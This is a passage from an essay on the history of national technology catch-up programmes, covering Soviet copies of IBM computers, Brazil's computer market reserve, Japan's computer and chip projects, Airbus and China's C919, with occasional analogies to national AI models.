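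The operating system, which manages the machine and runs other programs, was the most valuable thing to copy. But Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Programmers had to adapt them to different hardware, and managers found it hard to motivate talented young people to translate someone else's work. The system commands stayed in English, and some operators needed a dictionary to follow them. Many of IBM's application programs also needed changes because they required more memory or disk storage than the Soviet machines had.

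East Germany made the most faithful copy, the ES-1040. Its engineers took an IBM machine apart and measured its components. The CIA estimated that the work had taken at least 7,000 person-years by the time prototypes were ready for production. The East Germans also had better access to West German suppliers than the Russians did. The ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, whereas Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to run on the Soviet ES-1020. Close copying was possible, but it took a lot of skilled labour and depended partly on the Western industry that the programme was meant to replace.

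The bloc's own components limited how good even a close copy could be. The CIA's 1977 figures compare the original plans for four models with the machines that most customers received:

| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical actual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
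| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

Each had a quarter of the planned memory. A shortage of components also held back production. Until 1973 the Soviet Union made very few of the integrated circuits that the new computers needed, and the armed forces took the best of them. A deputy minister had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000 machines for the five years from 1971 to 1975, but the CIA estimated that the bloc built only about 1,700. By the end of that period it was making nearly 900 a year, so the programme was growing quickly from a very low base.

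Some mistakes came from relying on Western technical literature. The designers of the ES-1050, one of the largest models, mounted its circuits on 12-layer boards. Western articles had praised multilayer boards, but American designers had since lost enthusiasm for them because they were hard to make reliably. The Americans typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of circuits. The CIA suggested that the Russians had missed this change. Manufacturers publish promising ideas more readily than disappointments, so anyone who copies from publications may repeat mistakes that the leader has already corrected.

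A copyist also has to wait for the original, just as a company that distils an American AI model has to wait until it can use that model. IBM delivered its first System/360s in 1965. The Soviet Union began serial production of two small Unified System models in late 1972, more than seven years later, and large-scale production only in 1974. IBM's next generation, the System/370, appeared in 1970 and 1971. In 1980 the CIA reported that production of the Soviet bloc's equivalents was only just getting established, a lag of eight or nine years. IBM introduced a new generation after about six years, so a copyist who needed seven or more would always finish after the next one had arrived.

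American estimates of the Soviet lag varied. The 1977 report put Soviet mastery of computing roughly ten years behind the West's, while the 1980 report gave a lag of seven years for general-purpose machines in the mid-1970s. The first figure covers a wider range of technology, including storage and the way organisations used their computers. The 1980 report also forecast that the gap would grow to about 15 years, with the bloc in the late 1980s using machines like those the West had made in the early 1970s. Although this was only a forecast, the longer delay for the second generation also suggests that the gap was growing.

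Copying displaced some promising Soviet designs. Lebedev's BESM-6, from the late 1960s, could perform about a million operations a second, roughly three times as many as the ES-1040. But it had much less software, and its speed was of limited use to ministries that wanted to process payrolls. The Minsk factory stopped making its popular Minsk-32 to produce the ES machines, and Poland came under pressure to favour them over its own Odra computers, which it built under a British licence. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, recounts the political and personal struggles the change caused among designers.

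Copying does not account for the whole delay. Soviet computing was far behind before the programme began, and Lebedev would have needed the same scarce circuits to mass-produce an original design. The state also continued other work, including special-purpose military machines, and copies of the System/360 accounted for only about 17% of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975. But copying committed the civilian industry to IBM-compatible designs. Once thousands of customers had programs for those machines, Soviet designers, like IBM's Western rivals, could not easily offer anything else.

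### Brazil's market reserve

Brazil's military government let IBM and Burroughs keep making large computers in the country instead of trying to copy IBM's. From 1977, it reserved the newer and smaller kinds for Brazilian companies. The informatics law of October 1984, Law 7.232, gave this "market reserve" a firmer legal basis for eight years. The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 90.754, de 27 de dezembro de 1984* (1984) organised a council to advise the president on carrying out the law. The Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI) decided what companies could import and generally refused permission for a product if a Brazilian firm made an equivalent.

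The policy created an industry quickly. Brazilian firms made 614 microcomputers in 1980 and about 183,000 in 1986. They copied American designs, including Apple's and, increasingly, IBM's personal computer. In *Perspectivas da indústria brasileira de computadores*, Tigre (1986) judged the policy a success, noting that national companies held about half of the Brazilian market, a share he ranked third in the world after those of the United States and Japan. That share is weak evidence that the computers were good, because the law had removed most of the competition.

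Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, tested the quality more directly. They collected newspaper price lists for 513 models of Brazilian computer from 1984 to 1992 and estimated how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, added to the price. They then estimated what the same machine would have cost in different years and compared the results with similar estimates for the United States.

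Luzio and Greenstein found that Brazilian computers improved fast but never caught up with American ones. From 1984 to 1990 the dollar price of a machine of given quality fell by about 4.6% a quarter, or 17% a year. Yet a Brazilian buyer in 1985 got only as much for the money as an American had in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. They put the typical lag at three to five years.

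The price difference is less certain than the lag. Luzio and Greenstein write that a similar computer cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil, but their yearly ratios imply that the premium fell from about 87% in 1984 to 27% in 1988. Tigre and Botelho cite a premium of only 15% for microcomputers in 1989, but that is relative to England and France, where prices were higher than in America. The government froze the official exchange rate in 1986 and again in 1989, which distorts any dollar comparison. Brazilian buyers certainly paid more, but perhaps not twice as much by the end of the decade.

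Luzio and Greenstein estimated that buyers still lost $716 million from 1984 to 1988 because of the policy, about a third of what they spent on legal Brazilian microcomputers. The published version of their paper (1995) lowers the share to nearly 20%. Both estimates leave out the effect on industries that needed computers to become more productive. Car makers, for example, complained that the policy made it harder to get computer-controlled machine tools. For a general-purpose technology, these indirect losses may exceed what the protected firms gain. A government that limited its companies to a weaker national AI model would face the same risk.

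### Why protection failed to close the gap

Brazilian computer makers also had to buy many of their parts at home. Luzio and Greenstein report that basic electronic components there cost two to five times the world price because a few local suppliers dominated the market. The law protected those suppliers too, which made it more expensive to protect the computer makers. The most important parts, the microprocessors, still came from abroad.

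The reserve also gave too little reward to firms that tried to invent something. Jeff Seward, who has written a history of the policy, finds that companies with serious research programmes often lost out to local rivals who smuggled in components or copied foreign products. Small customers bought smuggled computers, since inspectors concentrated on large companies and public bodies, and local firms were left mainly with those larger buyers and public bodies. By one estimate, smuggling supplied 65% of the market for personal computers by 1991.

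Software caused the worst dispute with the United States. In September 1987 SEI refused to let six Brazilian computer makers import MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system for personal computers, arguing that a Brazilian firm, Scopus, already made an equivalent called SISNE (Los Angeles Times, *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil*). The refusal suggests that by then the reserve was hindering the industry it was meant to help. Washington had opened a trade investigation into the informatics law two years earlier, and in November 1987 President Reagan said he would raise tariffs on Brazilian goods to offset $105 million in lost American sales (Reagan Library, 1987).

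The policy ended partly because of American pressure, but it also had little popular support by the late 1980s. Even Colonel Edison Dytz, an architect of the 1984 law, was publicly criticising the policy by 1987. Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised during his campaign to dismantle it. The legal protection ran until October 1992, but before then buyers put off purchases in the hope of cheaper imports, and local firms cut their prices and closed weaker product lines. After 1990 quality-adjusted prices fell by about 15% a quarter, or nearly half in a year, and the lag behind the United States narrowed to about four years.

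Brazil had more than 60 makers of computer hardware in the early 1990s and six soon afterwards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel*. Five of the six had agreements with multinational companies. The industry had been protected for some 15 years before the market opened, and its prices fell fastest when it was about to lose that protection. These facts weaken a defence that supporters of the policy could offer, that the government opened the market too abruptly, in the middle of a severe economic crisis.

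### Scoring the programmes

| Outcome | France | Soviet bloc | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working product | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Parity with the leader | No | No | No |
| Independence from foreign inputs | Partly | Partly | No |
| Survival | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The Soviet bloc gets only partial credit for a working product because its early machines broke down often and needed far more staff than Western ones. The CIA reported that some dissatisfied users were sending their machines back to the factory to be converted to a newer model. French and Brazilian computers were more expensive or less popular than the alternatives, but they generally did what their owners had bought them to do.

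None of the three programmes came close to parity. The lag was at least three years in Brazil and seven in the Soviet bloc, so neither would have met a twelve-month test. The French score depends more on judgement, because CII started with a fairly modern machine built to a licensed American design. Licensing can shorten a lag quickly, but the licensee then depends on the licensor for the next generation. Japan did considerably better against IBM in the same period, so IBM's strength cannot fully explain the other programmes' results.

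The Soviet bloc went furthest towards independence because it made most of its own parts, but quality suffered. It still used Western chips, production machinery and magnetic tape whenever it could get them. France and Brazil had easier access to foreign technology, so they had less need to replace it. Brazil scores lowest because its manufacturers could not have continued without imported microprocessors, regardless of the law on national technology.

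The Unified System survived best by the definition used here, because factories in the bloc kept building later generations until the 1990s. They had captive customers for most of that time. When Russian and eastern European buyers became free to choose, they largely switched to Western computers, as Brazilians did. Survival is a weak sign of success while the protection lasts, because protected companies can produce new generations for years without becoming able to sell to customers who have an alternative.

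### What remained afterwards

CII's business survived within the Bull group, which the state nationalised in 1982. Bull continued to make large computers, and the French firm Atos bought it in 2014. Plan Calcul also created a public research institute for computing, now called Inria, which has probably been the plan's most useful legacy. In the 1970s the engineer Louis Pouzin led the institute's Cyclades project, an experimental network whose method of sending data in independent packets influenced the design of the internet. France gained little commercially from the idea, but the institute continued to train researchers long after CII had gone.

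The designs that the Unified System displaced had some successors in Russia. Lebedev's institute later developed the Elbrus computers for military use, and a Russian company still designs processors under that name. Military customers kept the work going because they cared more about having a domestic source than about price or how much software was available.

Brazil's surviving manufacturers had found customers that foreign firms served badly. The country's banks had branches across a huge territory and faced very high inflation, so they needed to move money and update accounts quickly. They began to automate early and supported local suppliers. Tigre and Botelho find that three of the Brazilian manufacturers that outlasted the reserve, Itautec, SID and Procomp, all came from bank automation. Their advantage was knowing what the banks needed, and they could keep it while buying standard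 hardware from abroad.

Tens of thousands of engineers had also worked in research and development under the reserve. Tigre and Botelho credit them with much of Brazil's early internet growth, when the number of host computers rose from 800 in 1995 to about 77,000 in 1997. Brazilian designers also built an electronic voting system that handled 35% of the votes in the 1998 presidential election. It is hard to know how much of this depended on the market reserve, since Brazil could have funded university training and research without raising the price of computers. The industry lost many of the people it had trained. Total employment fell from about 130,000 in 1988 to 100,000 in 1998. Many engineers opened small businesses, and American companies recruited others and moved them abroad. AI researchers are at least as mobile, so a government that trains them should expect to lose some to the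 leading developers.

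## Japan's computer and chip programmes

Japan succeeded where France, the Soviet bloc and Brazil failed. In the late 1950s it relied on IBM and other foreign suppliers for its computers. Within about twenty years its companies were exporting large machines that ran IBM's software, and in the 1980s they also took the lead in memory chips. But when the government tried to lead the world in computers for AI, with the help of many of the same companies, the companies did not want to sell the resulting technology.

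### How Japan caught up with IBM

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had leverage over IBM because the company's Japanese subsidiary needed official approval to send its profits home. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, describes how MITI pressed IBM to license its basic computer patents in return. From December 1960, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and several other Japanese companies could use the patents on identical terms. IBM also agreed to wait two years before making computers in Japan, so local production of its popular 1401 began only in 1963.

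MITI tried to keep out imported IBM 1401s, and public bodies gave priority to Japanese machines. Government offices used about a quarter of domestically made computers in the 1960s, according to Anchordoguy's *Mastering the market* (1988). The manufacturers therefore had to find most of their customers outside government, whereas the French company CII depended heavily on the state.

A patent licence lets a company use an invention, but it doesn't teach the company's engineers to build a good computer. Between 1961 and 1964, many of the Japanese manufacturers arranged to get technology from IBM's American rivals. Hitachi made its arrangement with RCA, for example, and NEC with Honeywell.

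MITI wanted to combine the manufacturers into one state-sponsored company, partly because the finance ministry disliked subsidising several firms at once. The manufacturers refused because they wanted to control their own production and sales. MITI settled for a compromise in which the state would support joint research and help to finance rentals, while the firms kept competing. Shimamoto thinks the compromise worked surprisingly well because it reduced the firms' risks without removing their reasons to compete.

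Most customers rented their computers from IBM. A manufacturer that rented out machines had to pay to build them at once and then wait years to recover the cost, which IBM could afford and its Japanese rivals could not. In 1961 seven of these rivals set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) under MITI's guidance. JECC bought computers from the manufacturers and rented them out for 1/44 of the price each month, so it took nearly four years to get its money back. The state's development bank lent it money cheaply. When a customer returned a machine, the manufacturer had to buy it back from JECC at its remaining book value, so a firm whose computers quickly became obsolete still bore the loss.

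From 1962 Fujitsu, Oki and NEC shared up to 350 million yen in subsidies for a first joint project to develop a rival to two large IBM models. They finished the machine in 1964 and never sold it, but used some of the technology in their own products. A second project, launched in 1966, had a budget of 10 billion yen over five years and aimed to build a computer that would outperform IBM's System/360 by 1971, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). By 1968 Japanese computers had already overtaken foreign ones in the home market, in number and in value.

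IBM's System/370 soon threatened that position. MITI responded by organising the six remaining manufacturers into three pairs and subsidising a new range of computers from each pair. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, reports considerable conflict between the partners, especially Hitachi and Fujitsu, and concludes that the six firms remained largely independent. All three pairs nevertheless produced their new ranges from 1974 onwards. The firms had finished developing these machines by the time the government fully opened the market in April 1976. The government had protected them for about as long as Brazil later protected its own manufacturers, with a much better result.

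Fujitsu and Hitachi made their M Series compatible with IBM's software so they could sell to IBM's customers. Fujitsu got expert help by investing, in the early 1970s, in a Californian company founded by Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360. It later manufactured computers for that company to sell in the United States. Hitachi sold its machines abroad through American and European firms. These exports spread the cost of each design over many more customers than a protected home market could provide.

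Marie Anchordoguy's history *Computers, Inc.* credits the government with encouraging keen competition among the firms it protected. It also describes the firms' problems with software, where they remained followers. Their hardware was as good as IBM's, but those making IBM-compatible computers needed to know what IBM would change next. In 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's technical secrets, and Fujitsu later paid IBM hundreds of millions of dollars in a dispute over operating systems.

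### The VLSI project

MITI's next big project began with a scare about IBM. Shoji Tanaka, a professor who campaigned for the project, recalled in Shimura (2016), *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, that Japan was just starting to make memory chips that held about a thousand bits (1K) when news came from the United States of one that would hold a million. In 1975 a senior member of NTT, the national telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took to be such a chip. Fransman (1990), *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, adds that IBM was supposedly going to use it in a new series of computers called Future System. IBM abandoned Future System in 1975, but people in Japan still expected it by 1980 at the latest.

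VLSI, or very large-scale integration, means putting a very large number of circuits on one chip. The project's members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Over four years they spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the state provided some 30 billion, or 43%, as interest-free loans. Sakakibara reports that the annual budget was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on chip research. But the head of the American company Texas Instruments remarked that his company could afford as much on its own.

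Politicians in the ruling party proposed a joint laboratory. The companies disliked the idea but accepted it to get the money, then spent about half a year arguing over where to put the laboratory. They chose a wing of NEC's research centre. About 100 researchers worked there, most of them on loan from the five companies. The director, Yasuo Tarui, came from a state laboratory and chose the researchers himself.

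The joint laboratory's six teams worked on problems that all chipmakers shared. Three looked for ways to draw finer patterns on silicon, and the others studied crystals, processing and testing. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the laboratory left out design techniques that were close to actual products. Applied work went to two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric and one for NEC and Toshiba. Both were spread across the companies' own sites and exchanged little information. Only 16% of the project's roughly 1,000 patent applications were for joint inventions by people from different companies.

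The project produced three types of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a thousandth of a millimetre wide or less. Tarui said that Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology and had probably passed it in electron-beam machines. About fifty other companies, including Canon, helped build experimental equipment. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70% to 80% when the project began to about half in 1980.

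Japanese firms then led the world in 64K memory chips and later generations, according to the Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects*. At their peak they held more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. A 2018 white paper from METI, MITI's successor, puts Japan's share of all semiconductors at 28% in 1975 and 52% in 1988.

It is hard to say how much of this the project caused. METI counts over 2.2 trillion yen in sales of products that used the project's results in the five years from 1983, but the companies would have sold some of those products anyway. Japan's consumer electronics industry was also buying more and more chips.

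### The Fifth Generation project

MITI started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, this time aiming to lead. *Aim of the Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran it, describes a new kind of computer for "knowledge information processing", which would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The researchers based it on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given that Hanako is Taro's mother and Taro is Ken's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, the computer can conclude that Hanako is Ken's grandmother. Useful problems might need millions of such steps, so the researchers planned to divide them among many processors working at once.

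The Fifth Generation project cost 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) over eleven years and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The VLSI project had spent more in four years. The engineers built five models of "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. They had first promised 1,000 processors, and a scientist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1989) pointed out that they had reached only 64 by then.

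They also had to change the programming language. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and can go back to try another if the first fails. This is awkward when hundreds of processors follow different rules at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the project switched to "committed choice", in which the computer picks the first rule whose opening test succeeds and ignores the others. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but programmers lost some of the automatic searching that had made Prolog attractive.

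The machines worked. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, describes a theorem prover whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and which later settled some open problems in algebra. Another program used past cases and the penal code to predict possible court judgments. But a committee appointed by MITI concluded that the results, although academically impressive, could not be sold by companies within a few years. All the main software ran only on the special machines, so MITI had to pay for a further two-year project to rewrite it for ordinary computers, and gave it away free.

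Ordinary computers had improved too quickly. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that one could criticise the project for naively trying to leap over conventional microprocessors, whose performance rose every year. If a special-purpose processor starts ten times faster than an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, the advantage disappears in five years. Manufacturers of ordinary processors could fund each new design from sales of the last, while ICOT had hardly any customers.

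The project might have done better if it had changed course. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought MITI had put basic research into a framework meant for industrial development, with stages, milestones and hardware fixed in advance. ICOT's account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, says the researchers planned each stage only at the end of the previous one. Both may be right, since ICOT could revise its detailed plans while remaining committed to building special machines.

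The Fifth Generation project's best result was probably the people it trained. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, found that the project produced an unusually large number of PhDs and future professors, and got engineers from rival companies used to talking to each other and to foreign researchers. As with Brazil's market reserve, the benefit was real, but a government could have got it for less money. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, complained in a New York Times story that critics who had first called it reckless later attacked it for missing its grand goals. Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

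### Why the results differed

Sakakibara thinks the expected IBM computer gave the VLSI researchers a clear goal and a deadline. IBM had cancelled that computer, but this didn't matter much because any future computer would benefit from smaller circuits. The Fifth Generation planners had to guess in 1982 what sort of computer people would want ten years later. They guessed wrong about the hardware, and AI later moved away from hand-written rules towards learning from data. Still, a clear goal can't be the whole explanation, since France, the Soviet bloc and Brazil were also trying to catch up with IBM.

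Competition helped Japan do better than France, which relied on a single company. But Brazil had dozens of computer makers and didn't catch up. The competing firms in Japan were large, diversified electronics companies that could pay for most of their own research. METI estimates that from 1973 to 1984 government subsidies to the five VLSI companies and their association came to at most 0.3% to 0.5% of sales. Brazil's firms had far fewer resources and sold mainly at home.

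Access to foreign technology was at least as important. The mainframe makers had IBM's patents and American partners, and by one estimate the VLSI project spent between a quarter and a third of its money on equipment from the United States. The Soviet bloc could get much less foreign technology. Such technology helps a country much more when it is following than when it is trying to lead. The Fifth Generation researchers were on excellent terms with foreign scientists, but nobody abroad had built the machine they wanted.

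This is encouraging for a government that can still buy chips and wants to build an AI model like the leaders', but less so for one that hopes to overtake them with an entirely different kind of AI.

### How long the lead lasted

According to a recollection in TechInsights' *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, Intel co-founder Robert Noyce compared the chip business to driving in fog. He said Japan had found it easy to "follow the taillights of the car ahead", but had to find its own way once it was in front.

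Samsung of South Korea became the largest maker of memory chips in 1992, about ten years after Japanese firms had taken the lead. The American chip industry as a whole overtook Japan's again in 1993, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. American trade pressure and SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987, played a part. Demand also moved from consumer electronics to personal computers, a change that Japanese manufacturers missed, according to the museum.

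The government tried to repeat the VLSI project. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, argues that the project's task had been unusually simple, because the width of a chip's circuit lines depended almost entirely on the equipment that drew them. By the 1990s engineers had to choose materials, equipment and transistor designs together, but the new consortia handled them separately. Two of the consortia worked in the same building but hardly collaborated, and they did almost the same research. Japanese manufacturers believed that NEC had started work on one important polishing process a year later than Micron and Motorola and two years later than Samsung.

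In 1999 NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses in a company later called Elpida. Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of 448 billion yen ($5.5 billion), after falling prices, competition from Samsung and floods in Thailand that reduced demand (AP 2012). *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival* notes that taxpayers had to cover part of the loss. The American company Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and still makes memory chips in its Hiroshima factory.

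| Outcome | Mainframes | Memory chips | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working product | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Parity with the leader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence from foreign inputs | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Survival | Yes | Yes | No |

The two successes count as parity because Japanese firms reached it, although they later lost their lead in memory chips. Japan was a leading memory-chip country in 1988, but by 2012 its only specialist manufacturer was bankrupt. A forecast for AI should therefore specify a date, since the number of states that ever catch up will probably be higher than the number at the frontier in any one year. Returning to the frontier can also cost far more than reaching it the first time. According to NEDO, a state research agency, Japan has budgeted 3.59 trillion yen for advanced chipmaking and new communications systems from 2020 to 2029, about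 fifty times the cost of the VLSI project before adjusting for inflation.

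## Airbus and other national airliner programmes

Japan caught up with IBM by keeping several companies in competition, whereas Western European governments caught up with the American aircraft industry by giving up their separate national airliners and building one together. Airbus, which they founded in 1970, now shares the market for large airliners with Boeing. China and Russia have more recently built their own airliners, using Western engines and parts that foreign governments later restricted.

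### Why so few companies make large airliners

An aircraft maker spends billions on design, testing and tools before it delivers anything. Its first aircraft cost far more to build than later ones, because the workers are still learning the job. The US Commerce Department, with help from Douglas Aircraft, estimated that after the fiftieth aircraft, every doubling of total output cuts the cost of building the next one by about 19% (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988, *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*).

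Suppose an airliner costs $10 billion to develop, the first one costs $300 million to build, and each doubling of total output cuts the building cost per aircraft by 20%. If airlines pay $80 million per aircraft, each sale from about the 61st onward brings in more than that aircraft cost to build, but the company has to sell about 490 to recover everything it has spent.

| Aircraft sold | Cost of building them | Revenue | Result after development costs |
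|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $25.5 billion | $32.0 billion | Loss of $3.5 billion |
| 490 | $29.2 billion | $39.2 billion | About even |
| 800 | $40.9 billion | $64.0 billion | Profit of $13.1 billion |

If airlines want 800 aircraft of this type, a single maker earns $13 billion, but two makers splitting the sales equally lose $3.5 billion each. Their real losses would be larger because they would undercut each other's prices and pay interest on the development money.

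Something like this happened in the 1970s, when Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas both introduced three-engined wide-body jets of similar size. By the end of 1984 Lockheed had delivered 248 and McDonnell Douglas 379. Both lost money, and Lockheed stopped making civil aircraft. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that the world market never supported more than two makers of closely competing aircraft, and perhaps only one without government help.

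Airlines' caution makes it even harder for a new aircraft maker to enter the market. An airline may fly an aircraft for twenty years or more, and throughout that time it needs spare parts and mechanics who know the type. CAPA's industry analysis *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* lists lifetime support, access to maintenance and a dependable supply of parts among the things customers look for. A new maker therefore has to convince airlines that it will still be in business decades later, and a low price cannot do that. A company that buys access to an AI model can switch much more easily, so new AI developers have less need to convince customers that they will last.

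### From national jets to a shared one

In 1970 Boeing had 60% of the world market and Douglas another 26%, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study from a think tank that favours industrial policy. European countries had been building jets for years, but in small numbers. By 1984, British manufacturers had delivered 514 large jets of four designs (the Comet, Trident, VC-10 and BAC One-Eleven), according to Baldwin and Krugman's figures, while Boeing had delivered 1,834 of its 727 alone. France sold 279 Caravelles but only ten of its later Mercure. West Germany's VFW-614 sold no better, because airlines preferred cheap propeller aircraft for short routes. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* says the project collapsed when state aid ended in 1977.

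Britain and France had already pooled their work on Concorde, but airlines took only 14. The economist Paul Seabright, in *National and European Champions*, concedes that Concorde had bad luck with American regulators, but he also calls it uncomfortable and designed to please engineers more than customers. Sharing the cost of an aircraft therefore did not guarantee that airlines would want it.

The French, British and West German governments set up a working group on a wide-body airliner in 1965, and in 1967 they agreed to pay the whole cost of developing it. Britain withdrew in April 1969. France and West Germany went ahead, and the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor to make the wings. Spain joined soon after the consortium was founded, and Britain returned in 1979. The French and German partners then held 37.9% each, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%.

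The planners had wanted an aircraft with 300 seats and a new British engine. They cut it to about 250 seats, which suited airlines better and let it use General Electric's CF6, an American engine that already powered the McDonnell Douglas jet. Airbus avoided the cost and risk of a new engine, and airlines got one that their mechanics could already maintain. The resulting A300 was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run than the American narrow-bodies, so it had no close competitor for several years.

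Governments funded Airbus mainly through launch aid, a loan that the company repays out of sales. Baldwin and Krugman point out that launch aid is nominally debt but works much more like a shareholding, because the government loses some or all of its money if the aircraft sells badly.

Airbus needed that protection, as it delivered only 57 A300s from 1974 to 1978. To win its first big American customer, it lent Eastern Air Lines four aircraft for a trial, and Eastern ordered 23 in 1978. Deliveries rose to 46 in 1982, then fell to 21 in 1983, after Boeing introduced the rival 767. A private company might well have given up then, but Airbus launched the smaller A320 in 1984. By October 2026 it had built almost 13,000 aircraft in the A320 family, more than had been built of any other airliner. Airbus won more orders than Boeing in 1999, 29 years after its founding, and overtook it in deliveries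 in 2003.

However, the number of leading makers did not rise. Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving one American maker of large airliners, down from three in 1970. Seabright doubts that the American competition authorities would have allowed the takeover if Airbus had not existed. Some economists think that McDonnell Douglas would have failed even without Airbus, but Airbus certainly took some of the sales the company needed to survive.

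### What it cost and who gained

Baldwin and Krugman simulated the contest between the A300 and the 767, and called the A300 project a "beggar-thy-neighbor and beggar-thyself policy". They estimated that it would lose European taxpayers about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, far less than the $10 billion to $12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested. Airlines everywhere gained from lower prices, at Boeing's expense. In the more realistic of their two main comparisons, Europe as a whole roughly broke even and the United States lost about $3 billion.

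Their estimate of the public cost depends heavily on how strongly airlines respond to prices. It varied from $300 million to about $2 billion across the range of responses they considered plausible. The economist Richard Harris objected that the study treated Boeing as unsubsidised, although many people outside the United States thought military contracts paid for some of Boeing's research.

Later estimates were more favourable to Airbus. In 1995 Seabright and Damien Neven estimated that governments would earn a comfortable return on their investment, again mostly at Boeing's expense. They expected only modest gains for consumers, because dividing production between more companies raised the cost of each aircraft. Ten years later, Seabright thought that events had confirmed the estimate. He was judging his own work, but the A320's sales support his conclusion. The estimate is also compatible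 with Baldwin and Krugman's study, which covered only the A300 and warned that the A320 might turn out differently. European governments lost money on their first aircraft and probably recovered it on later ones, so Airbus would have looked like a financial failure in 1985.

The United States has always complained that launch aid lets Airbus sell aircraft that no private investor would have financed. European governments reply that they expect full repayment and that the Pentagon supports Boeing. In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit subsidies. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, found that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement, consistent with a 5% rise in the manufacturers' production costs. This suggests that taxpayers had been funding part of the airlines' discounts.

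The agreement broke down in 2004, and each side took the other to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which eventually ruled against both. Neven and Sykes (2014) argue that the WTO should have measured the harm to Airbus by comparing its sales with what they would have been without the aid to Boeing. If Boeing could have made the lowest bid for an order without the subsidy, Airbus would have lost the sale anyway, and the subsidy would only have increased Boeing's profit.

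A truce in 2021 suspended tariffs on about $11.5 billion of goods, but the dispute resumed in 2026. In June the European Investment Bank announced a €3 billion ($3.4 billion) loan to Airbus for research and development. Rogelberg's *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, President Trump's trade representative, called it the bank's largest loan ever and warned in October that it might violate the truce. Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026) quotes an EU spokesperson who replied that Brussels remained "fully committed" to the 2021 deal. Airbus made a net profit of nearly €5 billion in 2025, so it no longer needs public support to survive, but its home governments and Washington are still arguing about that support 56 years after its founding.

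### The C919, the Superjet and the MC-21

China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC designed the C919 to compete with the A320 and delivered the first one in December 2022. Chinese airlines had 43 by the end of September 2026, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Each made an average of 3.2 flights a day, against 3.7 for an A320, so the C919 is a usable aircraft.

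The C919 relies heavily on foreign parts, although its manufacturer, COMAC, is Chinese. Its engines come from CFM, a joint venture of America's General Electric and France's Safran. CFM also supplies engines for the A320. COMAC had not yet begun fitting a Chinese engine in regular production in October 2026, according to CFi.CN's *美限供倒逼C919国产替代加速 长江发动机上机进程提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. The aircraft also needs imported avionics, the electronics that pilots use to fly and navigate.

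The American government has used this dependence as a bargaining tool. It suspended engine exports to COMAC for several weeks in 2025. In autumn 2026 the Commerce Department began limiting the number of parts it licensed for COMAC to prevent the company from stockpiling them, according to ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*. Chinese negotiators wanted a guaranteed supply of spare parts for the Boeing aircraft that China had agreed to buy. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China* reports that American officials were reluctant to give one because they might want further concessions later. COMAC's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026. CAPA partly blames tighter access to foreign components, but adds that COMAC's aircraft programmes are still maturing and its production has not reached the planned scale.

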